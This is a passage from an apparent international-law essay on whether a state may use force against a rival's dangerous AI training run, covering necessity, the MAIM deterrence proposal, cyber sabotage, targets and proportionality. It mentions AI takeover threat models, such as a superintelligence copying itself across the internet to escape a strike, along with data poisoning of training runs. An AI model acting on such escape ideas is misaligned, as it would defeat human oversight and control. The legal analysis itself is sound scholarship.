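With two weeks to act, almost everything depends on whether State B will order a pause. State A can ask for one directly, through allies, and at an emergency meeting of the Council. If the company rents chips abroad, State A can also try to get its access cut off. Covert sabotage might stop the run without a missile strike, but it raises its own legal problems. State A cannot seriously argue that only force is left unless it has asked for a pause. It has a serious argument if State B has seen the evidence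 and refuses, and no other quick measure is likely to work.

### Whether AI moves too fast for diplomacy

Supporters of a strike could say that this timetable is unrealistic. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Treaties usually take years, so the numbers would be out of date by the time diplomats agreed on what to count.

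Treaties take a long time to negotiate, but a pause can happen quickly. The American order of June 2026 took effect in about a day, and Washington and Moscow settled the Cuban missile crisis in thirteen days, though under the threat of nuclear war. State B can stop a training run before states agree on long-term rules.

A government can also have a long warning even if the training run is short. Cottier and Bye studied China's Horinger site with commercial satellite images, counting the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use. They could see which buildings were finished and estimated that the last would be running by December 2026. A government with its own satellites and spies should be able to do at least as well. It would usually know about a large cluster many months before the cluster could finish a dangerous run.

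However, satellites cannot detect better algorithms. If State B's researchers found a method that made an existing data center suddenly dangerous, State A might learn of it with only weeks left to respond. State A could fairly say that it had no earlier chance to act against that particular danger.

### An emergency of State A's own making

If State A watched the data center being built for two years and did nothing, critics could say that it created its own emergency, because it didn't use slower alternatives while they were available and now cites their absence to justify bombing.

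None of the seven Chatham House principles covers this situation. Read literally, the requirement that peaceful means be exhausted or unavailable favors State A, because an option that has lapsed is unavailable no matter why it lapsed.

The rule is stricter for the separate plea of a state of necessity. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles bars the plea if the state has contributed to the situation. The Court applied the same idea in 1997 in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, which arose after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. It held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the danger had been real, because Hungary had helped bring the danger about "by act or omission". "Omission" would cover a government that did nothing while the danger developed.

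That rule does not automatically apply to self-defense. The plea of necessity is strict partly because it can excuse harm to a state that has done nothing wrong, whereas self-defense is normally a response to an attacker. This difference helps State A if State B plans to use the system as a weapon. It helps much less if the danger is loss of control, because State B then intends no attack and its people would die in the strike because of another country's fears. The case for counting State A's neglect against it is therefore stronger when the danger is loss of control.

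In his answer to the Chatham House questionnaire, Warbrick suggested looking at how the European Court of Human Rights judges necessity. That court expects careful planning, and good faith does not excuse plainly inadequate decisions. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, and the court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the three were about to set off a bomb. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. Warbrick cautioned that this test is more demanding than the one for force between states.

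An absolute ban on strikes by states that had neglected diplomacy would be hard to defend. If the danger were real and State B refused to stop, State A's people would have to accept their deaths because an earlier government had failed to act. But if neglect never counted against a state, a government that wanted to strike would do best to avoid diplomacy until it was too late.

It seems better to treat neglect as evidence, as the judges in *Oil Platforms* treated the missing complaints. A court could doubt that a government thought force necessary if it had called the project a mortal danger for two years while letting its companies sell the project chips. If State A had let its options lapse on purpose, the strike would also fail the good-faith requirement in Principle 4. Even a government that had honestly misjudged the danger would have to use whatever quick measures remained.

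The standard should also depend on what each state could have done. A small country that makes no chips should not be faulted for failing to restrict their sale, and it may have had no influence over State B's company. But it could still have sent State B a warning.

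## Whether a strike would avert the threat, and what it may target

Even if State B has refused to pause the training run and no peaceful measure is left, State A must still show that a strike would help avert the threat. The Chatham House principles allow force only where it is necessary to end or avert an attack, so a strike that would do neither is unnecessary. O'Meara similarly argues that a state acting in self-defense may hit a target only if doing so serves a defensive purpose.

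The law does not require State A to be certain that a strike would avert the threat. An invaded country may fight an army it cannot beat, because resisting invaders is defense even if it fails. State A has a weaker case. Nobody has attacked it yet, so its only justification is a prediction that bombing will avert the threat. No rule fixes how reliable that prediction must be, but State A should at least hold force to the standard it applies to the alternatives. If it rejects inspections because they have only a one-in-three chance of averting the threat, it can hardly defend a strike with a one-in-four chance.

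### What a strike would leave behind

Whether a strike would avert the threat depends largely on whether it comes during or after training. A strike during training would cost State B the chips and any work it had not copied. Developers normally save the partly trained weights at intervals, so if State B had a copy at another site, it could resume from the last save once it found enough chips. The finished system needs far fewer chips to operate than to train, so a strike after training could destroy the machines that made the system but leave the system intact.

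*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, and that the only chance to stop it would come before it became superintelligent. If this is right, a strike to prevent loss of control could work only if it came early, when State A's evidence is weakest.

Bombing also leaves the researchers' knowledge intact. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training to another one. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, which makes a project less dependent on any one of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, predicts that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance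 the frontier without big data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats sabotage as feasible as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

Supporters of sabotage think AI projects will stay vulnerable for some time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This is a good reason to expect a strike to hurt State B, but how much depends on how many other clusters it has. Losing one large cluster might cripple a country with only two or three, but a country whose companies own dozens could move the training run to another within weeks, if its government was willing to displace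 other customers.

### Whether delay is enough

In most cases, then, a strike on one data center would delay the project without ending it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts an attack on an AI program as successful if it sets the program back by at least six months. That is a sensible test for a strategist, but necessity also requires State A to explain what the delay would accomplish.

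If State A fears hostile use, a six-month delay might give it time to repair the weaknesses that the system would exploit, or to reach a settlement. If it fears loss of control, researchers might find a way to make the system safe, or the two governments might agree on inspections. Without such a plan, State A would face the same danger half a year later and would have made State B angrier.

The chance that a delaying strike averts the catastrophe is the chance that it causes the delay multiplied by the chance that something done during the delay removes the danger. If, for illustration, these chances are 80 percent and 30 percent, the result is 24 percent, so a strike that is likely to hit its targets can still be unlikely to avert the catastrophe. The bombing also affects the second chance, because State B's engineers would probably be less willing to share their safety research with the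 country that had just bombed them. Iran, for example, suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes.

Delay can satisfy necessity if State A can name the measure the extra time makes possible, show that it could not have taken that measure sooner, and give some reason to think the delay will be long enough. A strike would be much harder to justify if the only plan for the end of the six months was another strike. State A would then have to justify an open-ended campaign, and should ask from the start whether that campaign would avert the danger.

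### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the vulnerability of AI projects could help keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state considering a bid for sole possession of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would not try. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. They present MAIM partly as a description of how great powers will behave anyway and partly as a recommendation.

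The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. But MAD deters by threatening retaliation, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, in which a state would disrupt a rival's project once it saw an imminent threat. The state would therefore have to justify any use of force under MAIM as anticipatory self-defense, the most disputed kind of self-defense.

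*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, seeks above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. It describes this as the most likely route to one state's dominance and a plausible way for a state to lose control of its AI. It recommends that governments discuss red lines, agree on ways to verify each other's work, set out in advance how sabotage would escalate, and avoid hardening their data centers in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

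Delaney lists the possible attacks in order of severity, drawing on the original proposal and on his own thinking:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centers;
2. covert physical sabotage that nobody can trace to a government;
3. repeated assassinations of leading researchers;
4. conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid;
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
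6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, to wreck electronics across a continent.

He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it. Starting with the mildest step fits the necessity test better than starting with missiles, because State A would learn whether milder measures work. But the failure of one step, such as hacking, does not make the next one, such as bombing, lawful. Each use of force must still be necessary to avert the attack.

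### Detection, red lines and the reply to critics

Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks the clear signal that makes nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see where it came from. But a government could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth going to war over, and could hide some of the work or spread it across many sites. Even a rival that could see the project might misjudge what the system could do.

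AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways surveillance can fail. The watching state may miss a real advance, or it may mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack needlessly. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state may pick the wrong data center, perhaps because its rival has begun hiding its most advanced work. This last mistake would be among the worst State A could make, because it would destroy a harmless building, alert State B, and leave the dangerous run going.

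The scale of a thorough attack is another difficulty. Mazarr, of the American research organization RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven advances. If he is right, destroying any single project may not remove the danger.

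Delaney roughly estimates the probability that the whole theory holds, taking China as the attacker. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and the last two depend heavily on how each government would react to the risk of war.

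Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025. They argue that many of the objections apply to a race for superintelligence itself, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without MAIM. MIRI's David Abecassis, one of the critics, had warned that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, it would take months to years, which leaves rivals plenty of time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

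There is a fair case that a vague threat can still deter, since it can still frighten people. But a court would have to decide whether a particular strike was necessary, and vagueness would make that harder to show. The recursion red line is less vague than most, but even it covers a gradual change. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress may already have begun, given how much AI coding agents contribute to building new systems. State A would have to explain why this run, rather than last year's or next year's, had become an attack it must avert.

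Some of the replies would weaken State A's case in court. If a recursion takes months or years, State A has that long to try something other than force. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful, because the threat of sabotage raises a rival's costs and pushes it toward less risky methods. Those benefits may be real, but the judges in the Nicaragua case held that a measure had to be more than useful to count as necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that, where talks have failed, an early attack can itself signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. An attack meant to send a message is closer to coercion than to self-defense, unless it also helps to stop the danger.

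If a rival hardens its project after intermediate steps have failed to stop it, the hardening by itself proves little about what its government plans to do with AI, although some would treat it as ample confirmation of hostile intentions. I expect almost any government would protect its data centers after another state had threatened to destroy them.

### When governments are tempted to strike

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied for RAND whether the pursuit of AGI could lead to war. They built a framework of the conditions that push states toward preventive attack and applied it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four main variables from the study's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

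- what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects;
- how well the different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how far the state regards conflict with its rival as inevitable.

Leaders are most tempted to attack when they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely, but they find an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from gaining one.

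This finding is a problem for State A's legal case. A government that bombs a competitor to remain the only power with AGI is protecting an advantage, which self-defense does not cover. If State A had the world's leading AI company, other governments would reasonably suspect this motive, even if State A's experts sincerely feared loss of control.

The variables also differ from the legal test. Leaders who ask whether force would be effective and its consequences acceptable may never consider whether peaceful means would work as well. They may also act on a fear of decline long before any attack is imminent, which the law forbids even if the strike would work.

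The study, as Clark quotes it, recommends spreading data centers out, protecting them better and building spare capacity, so that losing a few sites would not stop work on AGI. Mazarr proposes much the same, together with formal promises not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry. The MAIM proposal, by contrast, would keep projects vulnerable. If governments follow RAND's advice, a single strike will achieve less and be harder to justify as necessary, but an attacker may respond by planning a much larger strike.

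### Cyber sabotage as the lesser means

Specific necessity is the need for the particular force and target chosen, so it limits the choice of weapon as well as the choice of building. O'Meara writes that if a cyber operation below the level of force would effectively thwart an attack, necessity rules out both bombing and any cyber operation that amounts to force. State A therefore has to know which cyber operations count as force.

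No treaty specifies when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. Lawyers usually compare the operation's scale and effects with those of conventional weapons, and O'Meara thinks it is most likely to count as force when it has physical effects. In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, or deliberately corrupting the data an AI learns from, is unlikely to amount to force. They say the same of the vast majority of cyber operations, including some that disrupt a system or deny its owner the use of it.

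Stuxnet is the best-known hard case. Security researchers discovered this computer worm in 2010, after it had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by interfering with their speed controls. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility. Many lawyers call it a use of force because it destroyed machinery, as a small bomb might have done. Yet Corn and Jensen note that no state has made that claim. There is therefore little *opinio juris* on either side.

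If Stuxnet was force, its creators needed to satisfy the law of self-defense just as the pilots who bombed Natanz in 2025 did. Their choice of means would have been easier to justify, since the worm broke centrifuges and is not known to have killed anyone. But O'Meara thinks self-replicating worms fail the necessity test on their face, because they may reach computers that have nothing to do with the attacker. Stuxnet did infect machines in other countries. Its defenders can answer that it was built to cause damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so the infection spread much more widely than the damage.

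It also bought only limited time. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

An operation against State B's training run could be milder than Stuxnet. If it interrupted the computation without damaging the chips, it would probably fall below the threshold of force. State A would still have to consider the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide. According to Corn and Jensen, corrupting data may be coercive if the aim is to dictate the other state's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Stopping a run that State B has refused to stop comes close to that description. Corn and Jensen nevertheless think a state could design some forms of sabotage to slow a rival's AI work without breaking international law.

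Data poisoning would suit some dangers better than others. It might make a weapon unreliable, and Delaney notes that even a claim to have planted malicious code could stop a government from trusting its own AI with military tasks. But if the fear is loss of control, interrupting the training run would make more sense than secretly corrupting it, which could make the system less predictable and the danger worse.

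State A may argue that hacking would not work, either because it lacks the skill or because State B might restore the system from backups in a few days. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be effective, so a court should not assume that hacking is a practical option just because it is possible in theory. But State A would need evidence about its own capabilities and State B's defenses. It would also have to show that missiles would do better in a way that mattered. If either method would delay the project long enough to get inspectors into the building, the longer delay from bombing would not justify choosing it.

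The same reasoning applies to operations that amount to a use of force. O'Meara finds no rule that a defender must use the same kind of weapon as the attacker. But a cyber operation that ruined the chips and hurt nobody would use less force than a missile strike, and if it would stop the run, State A would not need the missiles.

### Which targets are close enough to the threat

O'Meara holds that defensive force should in principle be directed at the source of the armed attack, and only at military targets connected with it. He cites paragraph 51 of *Oil Platforms*, where the judges required the United States to show that the platforms were legitimate military targets. State A could show this more easily if the threat were hostile use and State B's armed forces were waiting for the system. If the threat were loss of control, there may be no military user. State A would then have to argue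 that a civilian building can become a military target because of what its machines are about to produce, and no court has accepted that argument.

**The training cluster** is the target most closely connected to the danger, because the run happens there. State A would need evidence tying this site to this run, and would have to deal with any other site that could take over. If the run were spread over five buildings and could continue on four, destroying one would achieve little.

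**A shared cloud facility** might rent part of its space to the project and the rest to hospitals, banks and shops. Only the project's part is connected to the threat. If State A could disable that part alone, the case for destroying the whole building would be weak even before counting civilian losses. If the facility only stores one of several copies of the weights, destroying it would not avert the threat. Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM should put AI data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure. This would also make it easier for an attacker to hit only the dangerous run.

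**A power station** is a less direct target. Cutting the electricity stops the chips without destroying them, so a dedicated plant or supply line might be a better target than the cluster itself. But the chips may soon run again if the site has generators or another grid connection. A public power station mainly serves people who have nothing to do with AI, and State A would have to explain why it could not cut off the data center separately.

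**A chip factory** has almost no connection to a training run two weeks from completion, because the chips are already installed. Destroying the factory could only prevent later projects, which are not yet imminent threats. The factory may also be outside State B. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company's factory would not become a source of the attack just because the company once supplied the project.

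Destroying a building does not destroy what its researchers know, which is presumably why assassination appears on Delaney's list. But killing a few researchers would not stop a run already under way, and their colleagues would share much of their knowledge. In a case of loss of control, killing the people who built the system could be disastrous, because they are the most likely to know how to shut it down.

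## What the force must be proportionate to

State A may choose the right target and still break the law by doing too much damage. Principle 5 of the Chatham House principles sets two limits on the amount of force. Under the limit of need, the force as a whole must not be excessive in relation to the need to avert or end the attack. Under the balance of harms, the force's physical and economic consequences must not be excessive in relation to the harm expected from the attack.

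The principle states both limits without qualification, but in the commentary Wilmshurst writes only that proportionality "has been said to mean" a balance of harms as well. As an example she cites the British Attorney General, who told the House of Lords in April 2004 that force must be proportionate to the threat and limited to what is necessary to deal with it. The sentence she quotes does not mention comparing the damage on the two sides. Vaughan Lowe nevertheless found both limits in the speech. In his answer to the 2005 questionnaire, he treated the limit of need as another way of stating necessity, and thought the name "proportionality" suited the balance of harms better.

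### How the two limits come apart

A small attack may take great force to stop. Christopher Greenwood imagined a state that could retake an uninhabited rock, or free a single hostage, only with many casualties. Such an operation might be necessary, because nothing less would work, but he doubted it would be proportionate. In Lowe's example, a state expects an attacker to seize an uninhabited island with a frigate and a dozen troops. Lowe thought this could not justify extensive bombing of the attacker's naval base.

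A vast threat may also take very little force to stop. Suppose soldiers find a truck carrying a nuclear bomb toward a city. Even destroying the village the truck is passing through might satisfy the balance of harms, given the loss of the city. But if the soldiers can stop the truck by shooting out its tires, the necessity limit allows only that. State A is closer to the soldiers than to the owner of the rock, because the training run may threaten everyone on Earth, but cutting a cable might stop it.

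### Whether the balance of harms is law

In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, Michael Schmitt argues that proportionality in self-defense limits a state to the type and amount of force required to stop the attack, and does not involve a balance of harms. In his view, harm to civilians matters only when more than one method would work, because the state must then choose the least harmful feasible one. If only one method would work, harm to civilians is a matter for *jus in bello*.

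Terry Gill takes a position between the two sides. In *Necessity and Proportionality ad bellum*, he requires the defense to be roughly commensurate with the scale of the attack, so a local incident does not call for a long or extensive campaign. He says this does not mean the harm on each side must match.

Other scholars do weigh the harm that force causes. O'Meara measures the total force mainly against its defensive purpose, but adds that its overall effects on civilians, other states and the international community must not be excessive. David Kretzmer, in *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum* (2013), thinks lawyers have neglected weighing this harm because they assume it belongs only to *jus in bello*. He argues that it also belongs in *jus ad bellum*, though necessity remains the main issue.

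In *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law* (2023), the political scientist Janina Dill quotes the International Law Association's recommendation that lawyers weigh the harmful effects of defensive force against the value of achieving its legitimate aims. The association does not explain whose interests count or which harms to include. Dill takes the lack of writing on these points as a sign that states and international institutions do not routinely make the comparison.

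The limit of need is therefore better supported. But without a requirement to balance harms, a state could lawfully kill thousands of enemy soldiers to recover Greenwood's rock if no less harmful means would work. *Jus in bello* would not prevent this, because its proportionality rule protects only civilians and their property. Few lawyers would be comfortable with that result, so State A would be wise to assume it must satisfy both limits.

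### Four things to measure the force against

Suppose a state has fired one missile at its neighbor, killing two soldiers. It has twenty more ready to launch and hopes to conquer the neighbor. The neighbor's lawyers could compare its response with the two deaths, with the damage twenty missiles would do, or with the loss of the whole country. They could instead calculate how much force it would take to destroy the launchers. Colin Warbrick raised this problem in his 2005 answer and thought international law had not resolved it.

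**The attack already suffered.** Gerry Simpson, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, described proportionality as a similarity in scale between attack and response. Dill finds that the International Court of Justice mostly compares the response with the past attack in this way. Daniel Bethlehem thought the Security Council did too. In October 2003, the Council declined to condemn Israel for bombing Syria, without loss of life, the day after an attack that killed 19 people. Wilmshurst rejects parity with past harm because it could excuse retribution or leave a state with less force than it needs to repel an attack. Parity is also useless for anticipatory self-defense, because State A has suffered no harm and even a single missile would be disproportionate.

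For anticipatory self-defense, Bethlehem preferred to measure proportionality against **the threatened attack**, together with the force needed to deal with the threat. Lowe's version of the balance of harms likewise uses the harm that a successful attack could reasonably be expected to cause. For State A, that would be whatever harm the finished system was going to do.

Malcolm Shaw, then a law professor at Leicester, thought force should be measured against the whole threat that an attack represents. An enemy that wants a few miles of land poses a different threat from one that wants to destroy the state. Warbrick similarly allowed more force when the state's survival was at stake. Sir Franklin Berman was warier because he thought the main difficulty was assessing the threat reasonably. Simpson saw the appeal of this approach but warned that it might make proportionality indistinguishable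 from necessity.

Under a means-end test, force must be proportionate to the aim of ending the attack. Kretzmer generally prefers this test to "tit for tat", although he thinks tit for tat may suit a limited attack. He observes that most arguments about proportionality are really about which aims are legitimate. A state may want to halt the present attack, prevent later ones by the same enemy, or deter the enemy from trying again. Gill would let it prevent further attacks from the same source, but only those in the reasonably near future.

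The choice of aim matters more to State A than anything else on this list. Stopping one training run might take one strike. Preventing State B from ever training a dangerous system might take a war against its chip industry, and preventing everyone from doing so might take decades of force around the world. Even if the run counts as an attack, only stopping it averts an imminent one, though all three aims can sound defensive. According to Dill, international law in practice lets the defending state choose its own aims. If that is right, the necessity limit restrains only governments that choose modest aims.

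### When the expected harm is extinction

In a case of loss of control, State A would say that it was trying to prevent the death of every human being. The balance of harms then seems to permit almost anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. The balance of harms compares the damage done by defensive force with the harm expected from the attack.
2. The harm expected from an uncontrolled superintelligence is human extinction.
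3. Almost any use of force would do far less damage than human extinction.
4. The balance of harms therefore rules out almost nothing.
5. The limit of need depends on what it takes to avert the attack, and not on how terrible the attack would be.
6. If proportionality is to restrain State A, the limit of need must therefore do nearly all the work.

Premise 2 does not hold for hostile use. If State B wants to dictate terms to State A, the harm might be the loss of State A's independence, which is grave but not unlimited. Killing millions of people to prevent it could well be excessive. Even for loss of control, the premise leaves out probability, and a small chance of extinction should weigh less than certain extinction.

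Someone might also object that State A may count only the harm to itself, since it is claiming self-defense, not the defense of mankind. As Dill points out, the International Law Association does not say whose interests count. If State A has 50 million people, this narrower count would limit the damage it could do abroad, but the limit would be too high to affect a strike on one building or even fifty.

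Premise 3 fails when the force could itself cause a global catastrophe. Dill argues that any defense likely to endanger the international community should count as disproportionate, even if a state's survival depends on it, but concedes that this is not established law. State A could answer that it was trying to save that community, but it would still have to weigh the extinction it feared against the nuclear war it might start. The balance of harms therefore still places some limit on force.

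The hardest objection is to premise 5. Suppose one salvo would probably stop the run, strikes on five sites would be somewhat surer, and an invasion would be surer still. If averting extinction requires the best odds available, State A always needs the larger operation, so extreme stakes remove the necessity limit as well. *Towards Unity?* (Liefländer 2016) includes "marginal" proportionality among the types of test that the law of self-defense might contain. A marginal test would compare the extra harm a larger operation does with the extra protection it provides. This test would not help here, because even a slight improvement in humanity's chances could outweigh enormous damage.

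Principle 3 suggests a better answer. It rules out a larger attack if a smaller one is likely to be effective, even if the smaller one is not the surest option. If one salvo is likely to stop the run, State A does not need an invasion, however much is at stake.

This reading keeps some restraint on State A, but "likely" might mean a 70 percent chance of success, and no government would calmly accept a 30 percent chance of extinction because the smaller attack was legally preferable. How much force State A could justify at the start depends largely on whether it would get a second chance. If it could see within hours whether the salvo had worked, it could start small and strike again if necessary. If a failed salvo would let State B copy the weights and hide them, State A would have a better case for using more force at the start. It would still need evidence that the additional targets could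 keep the run going, because the size of the danger would not show that they were connected to it.

A large invasion would usually be impractical because State A could not assemble an army, defeat State B and occupy the country in the two weeks before the run ended. If State B were small and poorly defended, however, State A might land troops to seize the data center and switch it off. Without a valid claim of self-defense, this would be a serious violation of State B's territory, but it might kill fewer people than missiles would. The necessity limit could therefore favor a brief raid over a bombing.

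Nuclear weapons are unnecessary against an ordinary building that a conventional missile can destroy. The case is harder if State A could stop a project only with nuclear weapons, perhaps because State B had put it deep underground. The limit of need would not forbid using them, but the balance of harms might, since the International Court of Justice told states to take the risk of escalation into account. *Jus in bello* would also still apply, and Dill notes that its bans on directly attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks apply even when a state's survival is at stake.

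So the argument mostly succeeds for loss of control. Weighing the harms would do little to stop a conventional strike, and the necessity requirement would limit State A only if its aim had to be stopping this run. If a government could redefine its aim as safety from all dangerous AI, it would face no effective limit.

### Counting the force as a whole

Wilmshurst applies proportionality to the self-defense operation as a whole and leaves individual attacks to *jus in bello*. The International Court of Justice did the same in *Oil Platforms* when it took the rest of Operation Praying Mantis into account. O'Meara adds that the assessment must include cyber operations as well as bombs and missiles. If State A hacked State B's air defenses, crashed part of its power grid and then bombed the data center, all three acts would count toward whether the force was proportionate.

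Suppose State A carries out forty strikes, each of which kills ten civilians and destroys something of military value. A lawyer might approve each strike under *jus in bello*. Schmitt writes in his Lieber Institute essay that this body of law gives no basis for adding up civilian harm across separate attacks or a whole campaign. The 400 deaths would be counted together only under *jus ad bellum*. For Schmitt, that total would matter only in comparison with other ways of stopping the run. O'Meara would also ask whether it was excessive in itself.

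Counting everything together can also help State A. A strike on a radar station has no direct connection to the training run, but it may protect the pilots about to bomb the data center. Schmitt allows a state to consider the danger to its own forces when deciding which options are feasible. Within a single operation, State A could justify the radar strike as part of the force needed to reach the target. The same reasoning would not justify destroying State B's entire air force if State A's aircraft needed only one safe route.

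The overall limit on force is weaker in practice than in theory. Gill applies both necessity and proportionality throughout the fighting because he thinks they would be almost meaningless otherwise. But Dill finds that even scholars who want continuing assessment do not argue that a state must sue for peace once its total force becomes disproportionate. A government planning a long campaign could reasonably expect that nobody would make it stop before the campaign was finished.

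### Strikes on rebuilt facilities

Suppose State B replaces the ruined data center within eight months and State A wants to bomb the new one. State A could call the two strikes parts of one operation, so that it does not have to show a new armed attack. Or it could call them separate operations, so that the deaths in the first strike do not count against the second. It should not be able to claim both advantages. If one continuing danger justifies both strikes, a court should add their damage together.

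After eight quiet months, State A would struggle to show that the first operation was still going on. Gill thinks the right of self-defense lapses when an attack has ceased for a prolonged period. In Just Security, Shany and Cohen saw a similar difficulty for Israel in 2026, because the ceasefires of the previous two years had ended or sharply reduced the fighting. They also considered whether Israel could claim that Iran had broken the June 2025 ceasefire by rebuilding its missile and nuclear programs, but they knew of no binding promise by Iran not to rebuild.

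State B has made no such promise either, so it would be free to build another data center. State A would have to show that a new dangerous run was close to completion, and the presence of chips would not prove that. Warbrick mentioned one measure that might help State A, which is the force needed to prevent a repetition when the other state will not give satisfactory guarantees. But that measure presupposes an earlier attack, and in a loss-of-control case State B has built something dangerous twice without attacking anyone.

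Counting the damage from repeated strikes together would rarely change the balance of harms if the danger were extinction. Counting the strikes together matters more to necessity. If each strike had delayed the danger by eight months, State A would have evidence by the third that bombing achieved little. It would then be harder for State A to claim that another strike was likely to avert the danger, or that no alternative could do as well.

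### A campaign against the chip industry

State A might decide to end the cycle by destroying State B's ability to make or use advanced chips. The targets could include factories, research laboratories, every large cluster and the power stations that supply them. Almost none of this destruction would be necessary to stop a run that already had its chips, and most of the later projects it prevented would be harmless. Gill's limits on time and place lead to the same result, since force against a threat from one source should not spread beyond what is needed to neutralize that threat.

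Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Iran, concluding that President Trump's determination to "obliterate" the country's military potential appears to violate proportionality. A strike on a chip industry would be harder to justify, because most of the industry's customers are civilian. Its loss would hurt makers of cars, phones and medical equipment. Under Principle 5, this economic damage counts against State A, even though purely economic damage does not amount to an armed attack under Principle 2.

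Schmitt would give State A somewhat more freedom. He thinks a defending state may strike military assets other than the units that carry out an attack, in order to make the attacker stop. State A might therefore bomb warships until State B ordered the company to halt the run. Schmitt's reasoning does not extend to civilian chip factories, and it fits loss of control badly, because the strikes would hit armed forces that had no part in creating the danger. O'Meara requires a connection between the target and the attack, which would rule out the warships too.

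A wide campaign is not always excessive. If State B had spread one run across thirty data centers and could finish it on ten, State A might have to disable more than twenty of them to stop the run. The number of targets would then result from how the project was designed.

### Regime change

Berman thought, for example, that self-defense could not justify a state in invading Iraq and replacing its government, even if the state called this the only effective way to deal with the threat Iraq's weapons of mass destruction posed to neighboring states. State A would face the same objection if it argued that only a new government in State B could be trusted with AI.

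Some state practice points the other way. Shaw recalled that after Uganda attacked Tanzania's Kagera border region in 1978, Tanzania fought its way to Kampala and overthrew the Ugandan government, drawing little serious criticism. By contrast, the coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 did not march on Baghdad or overthrow the Iraqi government. Warbrick thought the defeats of Germany and Japan showed that self-defense might sometimes justify overthrowing an especially recalcitrant government, though he noted that a people's right to self-determination also limits what an outside state may do.

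Uganda, Germany and Japan had all attacked other countries. The Iran war of 2026 is closer to an attack on State B, because the attackers' claim to be responding to an armed attack was disputed. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, sorts the US government's shifting explanations into humanitarian intervention, regime change and self-defense, and reports that most international lawyers do not consider most of these valid legal justifications. Proportionality is also harder to judge when a state announces several aims, because force that is excessive for destroying a laboratory may be modest for overthrowing a government.

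The case for regime change would be strongest against a government that restarted a dangerous run after every strike and refused every offer to negotiate. Even then, the government would probably finish the run before it could be overthrown. Overthrowing it could also make a loss of control more likely by removing the only authority in the country able to order the machines switched off.

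## Harm to civilians and other states from attacks on data centers

To judge whether a strike on State B's data center would be excessive, State A has to estimate what the strike would destroy. Until 2026 it would have had little evidence for this estimate. That year, armed forces attacked data centers in the Gulf, Tehran, Ukraine and Russia. All of these attacks took place in existing wars and none was meant to stop a dangerous AI, so they are poor precedents for a peacetime strike. They are still good evidence of how many people depend on data centers.

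### The Gulf and Tehran

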